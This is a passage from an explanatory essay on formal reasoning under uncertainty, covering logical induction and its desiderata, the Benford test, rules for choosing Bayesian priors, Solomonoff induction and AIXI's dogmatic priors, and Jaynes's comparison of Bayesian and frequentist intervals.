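| Uniform non-dogmatism | The reasoner gives some credence to an infinite list of consistent axioms all being true together |
| Universal inductivity | With enough time, the reasoner predicts sequences as well as an ideal predictor that no computer can run |
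| Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional credences roughly follow Bayes' theorem |
| Introspection | A reasoner who knows something also knows that they know it |
| Self-trust | The reasoner expects their future beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than their present ones |
| Approximate inexploitability | In practice, nobody can keep winning money from the reasoner by clever betting |
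| Gaifman inductivity | As the reasoner checks more and more cases of "every number has this property", their credence in it approaches 1 |
| Efficiency | The method is fast enough to use |
| Decision rationality | The reasoner spends computing time on the claims that matter to a decision |
| Counterpossible questions | Asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, the reasoner gives a sensible answer |
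| Old evidence | An oddity in Mercury's orbit, known long before Einstein, counts in favour of general relativity once Einstein thinks of it |

Some of these matter outside mathematics. Functional decision theory, for example, relies on sensible answers to counterpossible questions.

Computability rules out serious proposals, though it seems almost too obvious to list. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues, who wanted a reasoner to be both non-dogmatic and Gaifman inductive, defined probabilities for logical sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call these probabilities "quite desirable", but Sawin and Demski then proved that they have no computable approximation, meaning that no program, however long it runs, can produce guesses that settle on the right value for every sentence.

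No method can be computable, coherent in the limit and Gaifman inductive all at once, so the trouble was not limited to that proposal. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove a closely related result that helps explain why the three requirements conflict. Suppose a reasoner's credences obey the laws of probability, are right about simple sums, and reach 1 for any general claim whose instances are all true. The reasoner then has a credence of 1 in exactly the truths of arithmetic. A formula of arithmetic that described these credences would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved no such formula can do. Since a formula can describe any credences that a program can approximate, no program can approximate these.

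Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman inductivity because a computable method cannot satisfy it along with the other requirements. They did not argue that the intuition behind it was weak. As with the 1,000-ticket lottery, the proof shows that at least one requirement must be given up, but not which one.

### A toy problem with a numerical answer

Learning a statistical pattern in mathematics is hard to define exactly. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) approached the question through a toy problem about the sequence of numbers written 3↑ⁿ3. The first is 3³, or 27. The second is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and we will probably never know its first digit. The problem is to decide what credence someone who has to answer quickly should have that this digit is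 a 1.

Every number of the form 3↑ⁿ3 is a power of 3. The first digits of powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, under which the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For d = 1 this is log₁₀(2), or about 0.301, which the paper calls the only reasonable answer. An algorithm passes the Benford test if its credence in "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" approaches log₁₀(2) as n grows. It must also answer within a time limit too short to calculate the digit.

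The answer depends on the unproved assumption that no quick method predicts these digits better than their overall frequency does. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: The Benford Test*, the forum post that first set out the problem, uses slightly different numbers, for which a simple pattern sometimes gives a better prediction. Whenever n is a power of 10, the nth number is too, so it must begin with a 1. The right credence for those values of n is therefore 1, but someone who missed the pattern would give 0.301.

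The test is also easy to cheat, since a program can pass by printing 0.30103 whenever it meets a sentence of this form. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore generalized it to cover every sequence of sentences that is easy to recognize and whose truth values no quick program can distinguish from tosses of a coin that lands "true" with probability p. The algorithm's credences must approach p on all such sequences. They then gave an algorithm that passes the generalized test.

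The test had earlier exposed a flaw in a more obvious approach, described in the forum post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. This algorithm draws programs at random, favouring short ones, until one reproduces all the answers known so far, then uses that program to guess the next answer. It passes an easier version of the test, in which it predicts only the Benford sentences, but it probably fails when other sentences are mixed in.

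Suppose one of the others is the linking sentence "this number begins with a 1 if and only if that much larger number does." The probability that both numbers begin with a 1 or neither does is 0.301² + 0.699², or about 0.579, so about 58% of the sampled programs should guess that the linking sentence is true. Later there is time to calculate the smaller number's first digit, which turns out to be a 1. When a program then has to guess about the larger number, its best option is to stay consistent with its guess about the link, because if that guess was wrong, the algorithm will discard the program anyway. The algorithm therefore ends up with a credence of about 0.579 that the larger number begins with a 1, when the credence should be 0.301.

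Nobody fully proved the failure, and a commenter noted that the algorithm might instead assign the wrong credence to the linking sentences. Still, the example reveals a general fault. An algorithm that scores programs on their whole record rewards them for matching old guesses, even those made with too little computation. Identifying this fault seems more useful than knowing only that the algorithm gave the wrong number.

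Researchers kept extending the list. *Benford Test with Gaps* (2015) proposed a version of the Benford test that includes undecidable sentences, before anyone had an algorithm that could pass it, and proved that nothing could meet a similar but stronger requirement. It ended with the open question of whether one algorithm could pass the generalized test and also settle on coherent credences for every sentence. A year later, logical induction combined both kinds of property.

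### The logical induction criterion

The criterion comes from an older argument about betting. On that argument, a rational agent never accepts a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. For mathematics this is too strict. A bookmaker who knows one theorem that the agent doesn't know can construct a Dutch book, so only an agent who knows every theorem is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the standard until a reasoner with limited time could meet it. (Whether "cannot be exploited" is a neutral standard is a separate dispute.)

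"Logical Induction" treats each sentence as a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence on a given day is the price at which anyone may buy or sell the share, so a credence of 0.5 means a price of 50 cents. A slow deductive process, such as a community of mathematicians adding to a library of checked proofs, produces more theorems each day.

Traders look at the prices and place orders. A trader can be any strategy whose orders for day n a computer can work out in polynomial time, which means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. To value a trader's holdings on day n, consider every way of assigning true and false to the sentences that fits what the deductive process has proved by then. For each assignment,

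net worth = cash received − cash spent + $1 for each share held in a true sentence − $1 for each share owed in a true sentence

A trader exploits the reasoner if this number has a fixed floor across all days and assignments but no ceiling, so that the trader's possible profit is unlimited while its possible loss is bounded. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the reasoner. Any computable sequence of credences that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

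Suppose a reasoner's credence in "1 + 1 = 2" is 0.5 every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. By the end of day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, the most they could ever lose. On day 10 they hold ten shares worth $10 that cost $5. Each later share adds 50 cents of profit, so by day 1,000 they are $500 ahead. This profit grows without limit while the possible loss stays fixed, so the reasoner is not a logical inductor.

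A trader can profit even from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "P or Q" but neither P nor Q separately. A trader buys ten shares of P at 20 cents and ten of Q at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the proof of "P or Q" appears, at least one set of ten shares must be worth $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the prices don't change, the trader can keep doing this.

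Garrabrant and colleagues also require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, which prevents a paradox. A sentence can be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Without the continuity requirement, a trader could buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, making money at any price. With the requirement, a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. The paper uses this to show how to combine more and more traders into one "supertrader" and find prices each day that leave it almost nothing to gain. A computable logical inductor therefore exists for any deductive process.

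### How the other desiderata follow

Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors to satisfy only two of the desiderata, computability and approximate inexploitability. The ten between those two in the table all follow. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues 2017), a shorter version of the paper, also stresses this. Many of the proofs assume that the credences lack the property and then describe a trader who could profit from this forever.

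For example, suppose the credence in some sentence swings between 0.4 and 0.6 forever. A trader can buy a share at 40 cents, sell it at 60, and repeat, so a logical inductor's credences must converge. Or suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and on some day the credences in the three outputs for a particular input are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 1.2. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20, wait for the program to finish, and pay out exactly $1. If such errors kept occurring for new inputs, the trader could repeat this without limit. The sum of the three credences must therefore converge to 1, even while the reasoner has no idea which output is correct.

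The same method shows that a logical inductor learns to anticipate proofs. Take a sequence of theorems that are easy to write down but very slow to prove. A trader can buy a share in the nth theorem whenever it costs less than 90 cents on day n, wait for the proof, take a profit of at least 10 cents, and start again. So from some day on, the inductor's credence in the nth theorem on day n must be at least 0.9, however long the proof takes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could reasonably come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

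The argument for non-dogmatism uses a different trader. Suppose the credence in a sentence that nobody can disprove sinks towards 0. The trader spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. They never spend more than $1 in total, but they acquire an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 if the sentence is true. The credence must therefore stay above some positive number in the limit.

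### What the unification is evidence for

Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that their criterion describes part of good reasoning about mathematics. They compare it to Bayesian probability theory, which gains support from the many good properties that follow from the ban on Dutch books. The argument has some force because a single condition produces all ten desiderata, many of which Good, Gaifman, Savage and others proposed for their own reasons long before the criterion existed. A method adjusted to fit the desiderata one at a time would gain little support from fitting them. Beck and Jahn similarly think a good normative model should reproduce accepted verdicts from a few assumptions.

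However, the same researchers assembled the list, met most of its requirements, and chose the exact form in which to meet them. The obvious form of non-dogmatism is that a reasoner should never be certain of anything without a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that logical inductors break this rule. They prove that a logical inductor remains one if its credences are changed on finitely many days, so on day 23 it could have a credence of 0 in every sentence, including "1 + 1 = 2". They also prove that its credences in unprovable sentences don't converge to 1, but this is weaker than the intuition that put non-dogmatism on the list.

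Most of the other results have the same gap. In the Benford test, 0.301 intuitively seemed the only reasonable credence for a single question that someone has to answer now. The formal test applies only as n grows without limit, so an algorithm that answers 0.9 for the first billion sentences can still pass. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their convergence bounds are poor and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

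Mercier and colleagues object to credences that a program can compute only in the limit, and their objection applies to logical induction, though they don't discuss it. The user can't tell at any finite stage how close the current value is to the final one. For beings with finite time, they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile." They accept that statisticians also rely on results about very large samples, but those results often come with a known rate of convergence, and sensible scientists don't trust them on finite data without a reasonable rate.

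One defence is that nothing better is possible. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer say in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) that no theory could tell people at what odds to bet on a single mathematical conjecture. At most, it can require them to learn good odds over a long series of similar bets. This seems a fair reply to anyone who demands a verdict on an isolated question, but it doesn't explain the lack of a useful guarantee about how long the learning takes.

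The ten successes are also less independent than they look. Most mean that a certain kind of error will not continue forever if an efficient trader could profit from it, and the criterion rules out all such errors at once. Logical inductors do not meet the requirements of efficiency or decision rationality, and Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear how they do on counterpossible questions and old evidence. Both failures concern how to use limited time well, the difficulty that made logical uncertainty a problem in the first place. So the fact that one criterion unifies the successes is good evidence that it describes learning about mathematics in the long run, but much weaker evidence that it describes how a limited reasoner should think today.

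Some researchers also disagree about which desiderata are worth having. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, told Demski in an online exchange that it is better to judge an algorithm by the desiderata it satisfies than by how it works internally. Kosoy argued that people can only speculate about how intelligent agents work but should be able to say what an intelligent agent is. Kosoy usually asks for a regret bound, which limits how far an agent's rewards fall short of those of the best available strategy. Kosoy also doubted that reasoning in formal logic contributes much to good action.

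Demski replied that he cares about desiderata too but is less sure which ones are right, so he looks for criteria that capture things people evidently do, such as estimating whether an unproved claim is true. He thinks logical induction greatly clarified what it means to do this well, though it is so impractical that people must do it some other way. His approach allows a criterion to be valuable before anyone shows that it improves decisions. But the approach also relies more on intuition, because someone has to judge which human habits of thought are worth capturing.

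### Later alternatives

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) proposes replacing it with a different betting market, whose prices no trader in it can exploit, and argues that logical induction does not extend easily beyond formal logic. Mercier and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement, under which a reasoner need not know every theorem, but one who has learned A, and that A implies B, should be certain of B.

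Oesterheld and colleagues start from decisions instead of credences. In their example, an agent chooses between a guaranteed payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Standard Bayesian theory implies only that the agent should calculate the digit, which is probably impossible. Intuitively, if nobody can predict the digit better than chance, the agent should take the 0.6.

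The agent faces a long series of choices and states the reward it expects from each. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The criterion has two parts. First, in the long run, the agent must not expect more on average than it gets. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing that hypothesis's recommendations. It may continue to reject the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promised rewards by a total that grows without limit.

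Suppose each choice is between a new, unpredictable binary digit of pi and a sure amount x, which varies. Following the hypothesis "take x, and expect x" always yields the expected amount, so the agent must eventually expect at least x. Following the hypothesis "take the digit, and expect slightly less than 0.5" yields more than expected on average, so the agent must eventually expect at least about 0.5. Since the agent may not expect more than it gets, it must earn the larger of the two amounts on average. It can do that only by nearly always taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure amount when x is above it.

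An agent can meet this criterion using only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, although the guarantees still hold only in the limit. Agents that meet it learn to avoid Dutch books, value unpredictable bets at their average payoff, and take one box in Newcomb's problem. But Oesterheld and colleagues do not know how to modify the criterion so that it also implies the coherence properties of logical induction. Each of the two criteria therefore implies a different group of desirable properties, so the fact that many good properties follow from one is not enough reason to choose it over the other.

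## How are priors tested against cases?

A logical inductor can begin with almost any credences, because the logical induction criterion restricts only the long run. A Bayesian reasoner also needs a starting point, called the prior, which is the set of probabilities the reasoner has before seeing the evidence. Conditionalization only specifies how to change the prior. Statisticians and philosophers have proposed many rules for choosing one, and they have often revised a rule because of a single awkward case.

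### From indifference to invariance

The oldest rule is the principle of indifference, which requires equal credence in two possibilities when one has no more reason to believe either than the other, as with the faces of a die. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* illustrates the problem with this rule using an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. In one version, a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot, and we know nothing else about them. If every length is equally likely, the probability that the next cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. But a cube with a half-foot side has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic foot, so if every volume between 0 and 1 cubic foot is equally likely, the probability is 1/8. If every face area is equally likely, it is 1/4.

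Most people don't know which answer is right, but the case still counts against the principle, because the probability surely can't depend on whether someone describes a cube by its side or its volume. This intuition led to a new desideratum, invariance, which is that a rule for choosing priors should give the same probabilities however one describes the unknown quantity.

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, was dissatisfied with the constant prior for this reason, according to *Deterministic Objective Bayesian Analysis for Spatial Models* (2023), and proposed another rule:

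prior density at θ is proportional to √I(θ)

Here θ is the unknown quantity and I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the possible data change when θ changes slightly. Suppose an inspector will measure the next cube's side with a ruler whose errors are equally large for long and short sides. Then I(θ) is the same for every length, so the prior is uniform over lengths and the answer is 1/2. If the inspector describes the same measurement by the volume V, the rule gives a density proportional to V^(−2/3), because a given change in volume alters the side of a small cube more than that of a large one. Under this density, the probability that V is at most 1/8 is (1/8)^(1/3), which is again 1/2.

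The two descriptions now agree, but only because the measurement stayed the same. If the inspector measured volume directly, with equally large errors for all volumes, the rule would give 1/8. The prior therefore depends on the planned measurement, which seems strange if it is supposed to express ignorance about the cubes. Invariance also doesn't single out Jeffreys's rule, since *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) points out that other priors may be invariant too. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) warns that in some standard problems the rule gives a "prior" whose total is infinite, so the statistician has to check that the probabilities after seeing the data make sense.

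Jeffreys did not always follow his own rule for choosing priors. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes measuring m different quantities with an instrument whose typical error, σ, is unknown. The rule gives a prior proportional to 1/σ^(m+1). With two measurements of each quantity, the resulting estimate of σ² is about half the true value, even after thousands of quantities have been measured. Jeffreys used 1/σ instead. This counterexample is more secure than most in decision theory, because anyone can prove that the estimate is wrong. But Jeffreys also seems to have set the rule aside when its results merely differed too much from current practice, which is a much weaker reason.

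### A prior rejected by a limiting case

Another way to test a prior is to apply it to increasingly extreme data. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether k variables, such as rainfall and temperature, help to predict crop yields. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under a model that uses the variables, divided by the probability of the same data under a model that does not. A Bayes factor of 6 multiplies the odds in favour of the model that uses the variables by 6.

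To calculate it, the researcher needs a prior for the size of the variables' effects. The economist Arnold Zellner proposed the g-prior, a normal distribution centred on zero whose width grows with a number g that the researcher picks. With n observations, the result is:

Bayes factor = (1 + g)^((n − k − 1)/2) ÷ (1 + g(1 − R²))^((n − 1)/2)

R² is the share of the variation in yields that the variables account for. With five observations, two variables and g = 5, the Bayes factor is 6 ÷ (1 + 5(1 − R²))². This is 2.7 when R² is 0.9, 5.4 when it is 0.99, and 6 when the fit is perfect.

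If the variables were irrelevant, random variation would almost never produce a perfect fit, so we would expect the Bayes factor to grow without limit as R² approaches 1, as *Bayes Factor Consistency for Unbalanced ANOVA Models* (2012) explains. But with a fixed g, it never exceeds (1 + g)^((n − k − 1)/2). Statisticians call this the information paradox, and *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem* (2010) calls the behaviour "disturbing".

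A larger g raises the ceiling but leads to a second problem, Bartlett's paradox, which *The Pearson Bayes factor* (2020) also describes. With g = 1,000,000 and R² = 0.99, the Bayes factor in the example is about 0.01, so a nearly perfect fit would be evidence of about 100 to 1 against the variables. This happens because a very wide prior gives most of its probability to enormous effects and hardly any to effects of the size observed.

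The usual repair is to treat g as unknown and give it a prior. In the version that Zellner and Aloysius Siow proposed in 1980, the density of g falls off like g^(−3/2) when g is large. The new Bayes factor is the average of the old ones over all values of g. At a perfect fit in the example, this is the average of 1 + g, which is infinite under that density, so the ceiling disappears. *Revisiting High Dimensional Bayesian Model Selection for Gaussian Regression* (2019) traces the idea to Jeffreys, who had used a distribution with similarly thick tails to fix the same paradoxes in a simpler problem. *Consistency of Bayes factors for linear models* (2025) notes that the integral for this average has no closed form, so a computer has to approximate it.

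Real data never fit perfectly, but the limiting case still matters in small samples, where the ceiling can be low enough to affect ordinary conclusions. With two variables, five observations and g = 5, the ceiling is 6. With 100 observations and g = 100, it is about 10⁹⁷, too high for anyone to notice. *On the Ubiquity of Information Inconsistency for Conjugate Priors* (2017) sensibly investigates which priors have a ceiling, how high it is and when the problem starts to show.

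*Block Hyper-g Priors in Bayesian Regression* (2014) found further odd behaviour in several of the repaired priors by taking different limits. *Dirichlet process mixtures of block g priors for model selection and prediction* (2024) describes one such failure, the conditional Lindley paradox. When a variable in both models has a very large effect, the Bayes factor favours the smaller model too strongly, whichever model is true.

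### Imaginary results

I. J. Good described a general form of this test in 1950 and called it the device of imaginary results. The reasoner imagines some data, works out what the prior would then imply, and asks whether that is believable.

For example, someone who thinks a coin is probably fair might choose a prior equivalent to having seen 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. If the first 100 real tosses all come up heads, the probability of heads on the next toss under this prior is (500 + 100) ÷ (1,000 + 100), or about 55%. Almost anyone would by then suspect a two-headed coin, so the prior doesn't express what this person believes. A prior equivalent to five heads in ten tosses would give about 95%. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) reads Good's device slightly differently, as the principle that every prior should be interpretable as the result of an imaginary past experiment. The reasoner then has to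 decide how many imaginary tosses would justify their confidence.

Statisticians now do something similar by computer, using prior predictive checks. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) credits Good with the underlying idea and describes the steps. The researcher picks a summary of the data, such as an average reaction time, and decides which values would be surprisingly extreme. The computer then draws parameters from the prior and uses them to simulate many datasets. If too many simulated results are extreme, the researcher changes the prior.

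These checks can expose strong assumptions in a prior that looks harmless. Suppose a researcher models the chance that a treatment succeeds as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b)) and, hoping to assume very little, gives b a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. About 65% of the prior probability then falls on success rates below 1% or above 99%. A standard deviation of 1.5 spreads the probability fairly evenly across success rates. *Using history matching for prior choice* (2016) uses a similar check to rule out overly wide priors in a similar model.

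This still compares a model with intuition, but in a more disciplined way than most toy problems allow, because experts are judging measurable things they know from experience. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that because the data in the check are simulated, researchers can refine a model without repeatedly reusing the real data. They can then test the refined model against the real data, which fits the view in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) that a prior is a testable part of a model. Newcomb's problem offers nothing comparable. However, researchers must still choose which summary to look at, and the cognitive-science workflow describes this as "more an art than a science".

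### A prior for every subject

Prior predictive checks need someone who knows the subject. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed a prior for all subjects at once. Write the data as a string x of 0s and 1s, and choose a universal Turing machine U, an idealized computer that can run any program. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the prior as follows:

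M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output on U begins with x

A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program contributes about one millionth. After seeing x, the reasoner's credence that the next digit is a 1 is M(x followed by 1) ÷ M(x).

The prior keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and favours the simpler ones. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses a toy problem to show why some such preference is necessary. An unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range, and the data show that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Most people would guess that it also turns 0 into 0, because f(x) = x fits the data. But f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, if the arithmetic wraps round at 19, and it turns 0 into 9. In total, 19¹⁶ functions fit, and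 equally many of them give each possible answer, so favouring 0 requires something other than the data.

The prior also limits how much worse its predictions can be than a rival's. Errors are measured by log loss, the sum of −log₂ of the probability a predictor gave to each digit that occurred. If a rival predictor has a program of L bits, M(x) is at least 2^(−L) times the probability the rival gives to x, so the total log loss under M exceeds the rival's by at most L bits, however long the data. If some computable process generates the data, the predictions almost certainly converge to the true probabilities. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, quotes a leading textbook's suggestion that the approach "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction.

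No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior's predictions, for a reason that goes back to an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable predictor, a computer can produce a sequence by always choosing a next digit that the predictor considers at most 50% likely. The predictor never learns this sequence, so no computable method can learn every computable pattern. The Solomonoff prior does learn them all, so it must be uncomputable. Being computable and learning every computable pattern are both plausible desiderata, but as with Gaifman inductivity, the two cannot both hold.

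The prior also depends on the choice of universal machine, U. Any program for one universal machine will run on another with a translator of some fixed length, c bits, so changing the machine adds at most c bits to the total loss. But c can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg points out that for any given string, there are two machines whose priors disagree about its probability by any factor one chooses. Choosing a machine raises the same difficulty as choosing between length and volume in the cube factory.

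Supporters reply that the predictions will converge given enough data. They also reply to the computability objection that computers can approximate the ideal. Sterkenburg reports an argument by the philosopher Sven Neth that these two replies conflict, since the predictions of two computable approximations need not converge.

### When the predictor has to act

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea to an agent called AIXI. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, as in this simplified formula:

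value of a policy = sum over all environments of 2^(−length of the environment's shortest program) × expected reward in that environment

Shane Legg and Hutter later used essentially the same sum to define intelligence, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper bound on machine intelligence.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how badly this can go wrong. For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", they construct a "dogmatic prior". They imagine an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments while the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. They then combine this "hell" with the ordinary mixture, for example with weights of 1 and 0.01 respectively. The result is still a universal prior, because every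 computable environment has some weight.

While AIXI follows the policy, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so its credence that departing from the policy leads to hell stays at about 99%. Departing is worth at most 0.01 ÷ 1.01, or just under 0.01, so AIXI keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third digit right. AIXI then averages 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2.

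A pure predictor would recover from a bad prior because it observes the next digit whatever it predicted. AIXI observes only the results of the actions it takes, and here it never takes the action that would correct its mistake. AIXI's intelligence score can therefore be arbitrarily close to the minimum if one machine defines intelligence and another defines AIXI's prior. For some machines, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for agents with a fixed lifetime. Its machine scrambles the agent's actions in every possible way, with equal weight on each, so the agent expects the same reward whatever it does.

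Another argument for AIXI didn't depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. If a rival would act differently from a given policy at some point, some computable environment leads both to that point, then gives the policy a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0 forever. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment. Pareto optimality is therefore no reason to prefer AIXI to any other policy, though *Quantum AIXI* (2025) still lists it among AIXI's properties.

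One could reply that only an unnatural machine gives such priors. Leike and Hutter agree that these machines should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. One proposed test is whether the machine and some ordinary reference machine can imitate each other with short translators. This doesn't clearly exclude the dogmatic machine, which in the example above needs a translator of only 7 bits to imitate the ordinary one. If the policy is simple, the translator in the other direction can be fairly short too. The test also requires choosing a reference machine. For now, the main reason to call the dogmatic machine unnatural is that it makes AIXI behave stupidly, which is an intuitive verdict about a case.

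Another fix is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says that this can alleviate the problem, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes a new agent that sometimes acts at random. But Leike and Hutter note that one exploring agent must try actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can even meet the long-run standard by walking into a trap, because its later actions may be the best available there.

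### Is there still an ideal prior?

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, though they allow that it may still serve as a "gold standard" for AI. The guarantees for prediction survive their results, but Sterkenburg doubts that even these make the Solomonoff prior a useful ideal. For any computable method, one can choose a machine and a limit on computing time that make the method an approximation of the prior. Recent claims that language models approximate Solomonoff induction therefore mean little without an independent argument for a particular machine. Any computable approximation also loses the prior's main attraction, the ability to learn every computable pattern.

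Averaging over all universal machines still requires choosing how much weight each machine gets. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that such averages are just the Solomonoff priors again. *Realism about the external world* (2026) suggests relying only on predictions that hold for every machine. This is safe, but it leaves very little to say about a single prediction from limited data, where the machines can disagree most.

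Ebtekar and colleagues offer a more promising defence, which gives up the search for absolute simplicity. They define a prior relative to an "information vantage point", meaning everything the reasoner can already consult. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but for a computer with internet access a short command will fetch it. They then prove that, up to a constant,

extra log loss compared with a rival ≤ information about the data that is in the rival's program but not in the vantage point

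Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can be expected to create such information. Roughly, a rival can do much better only if someone has already built part of the answer into it. Instead of asking which machine is natural, we can then ask what the reasoner has access to, which is easier to answer. But the claim is also weaker, because each vantage point now has its own ideal, and Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the ideal may predict badly. They guarantee only that no realistic alternative would do much better.

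The guarantee doesn't protect AIXI from a dogmatic prior, because an agent with such a prior predicts the results of its own policy well and can still have a low log loss. The guarantee also fails if we count mistakes instead of measuring log loss. If the predictor must output 0 or 1 each time, a sequence like Putnam's makes it wrong about every digit, while one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that such a sequence does not seem "natural", so they too rely on a judgment about which cases should count.

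## What has statistics learned from judging methods by simple examples?

Awkward cases led Bayesian statisticians to replace one prior with another, and statisticians have also used simple cases to argue about whether to be Bayesian at all. The Bayesians' main rivals, the frequentists, define probability as how often something happens in the long run. A fixed quantity, such as the distance to a star, doesn't vary from one experiment to the next, so frequentists don't assign probabilities to its possible values. Instead, they judge a method by how often it would be right if people used it repeatedly.

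In many common problems, Bayesian and frequentist methods give nearly the same numbers, so everyday use does little to decide between them. In 1976 the Bayesian physicist E. T. Jaynes solved six common problems with both schools' methods and used common sense to judge the answers wherever they differed. He reported that the Bayesian answer was never worse and sometimes much better. *The Promise of Bayesian Inference for Astrophysics* (Loredo, 1992) takes the same approach, using toy problems that magnify the difference "to where common sense can confidently judge between the methods".

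### Jaynes's impossible interval

In Jaynes's best-known problem, a chemical protects a device from failure until it runs out after θ days. The device then fails at a random time, on average one day later. An engineer can't see when the chemical runs out, so has to estimate θ from the failure times. The probability density of a failure at time x is e^(θ − x) if x is greater than θ, and zero otherwise. Three devices fail after 12, 14 and 16 days.

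A frequentist can answer with a 90% confidence interval. This is an interval from a procedure that captures the true value in 90% of repeated experiments, whatever the true value is. Since failures come on average one day after θ, a natural estimate of θ is the average failure time minus one, or 13. To get an interval, let y be the amount by which the average of the three failure times exceeds θ. The density of y is proportional to y²e^(−3y), and the shortest range containing 90% of the probability runs from 0.147 to 1.827. The average here is 14, so θ is 14 − y, and the interval is:

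14 − 1.827 to 14 − 0.147, or about 12.17 to 13.85

(Loredo, like Jaynes, gives the interval as 12.15 to 13.83, apparently because of a sign error that doesn't affect the argument.) But one device failed after 12 days, so θ cannot be more than 12, and every value in the interval is impossible.

Bowen (2023), in *How long will my machine last?*, derives the Bayesian answer step by step. The prior is flat, meaning that it favours no value of θ over any other. Multiplying the densities of the three failures gives e^(3θ − 42) for any θ up to 12, and zero above that. Rescaled so that the total probability is 1, this becomes:

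density of θ = 3e^(3(θ − 12)) for θ up to 12

The values just below 12 are the most probable. The shortest interval with 90% of the probability therefore ends at 12 and starts at 12 − ln(10)/3, or about 11.23, where e^(3(θ − 12)) equals 0.1. This interval contains only possible values and is less than half as long as the other one.

In the long run, 90% of the frequentist procedure's intervals still contain θ, as its definition requires. The 10% that miss θ include those from the roughly 2.7% of experiments in which the average lies so far above the earliest failure that the whole interval is impossible. Loredo objects that an engineer can tell from the data when this has happened, and calls such a group of samples a recognizable subclass. Because the intervals in this subclass always miss θ, the others must contain it more than 90% of the time, so they are longer than they need to be.

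However, a frequentist can use the earliest failure instead of the average. The earliest failure comes more than t days after θ only if all three failures do, which has probability e^(−3t). This equals 0.1 when t is ln(10)/3, or about 0.77. So in 90% of experiments, the earliest failure comes within 0.77 days after θ. If the earliest failure is at 12, the 90% confidence interval for θ is 11.23 to 12. This is the same as the Bayesian interval, and the calculation uses no prior.

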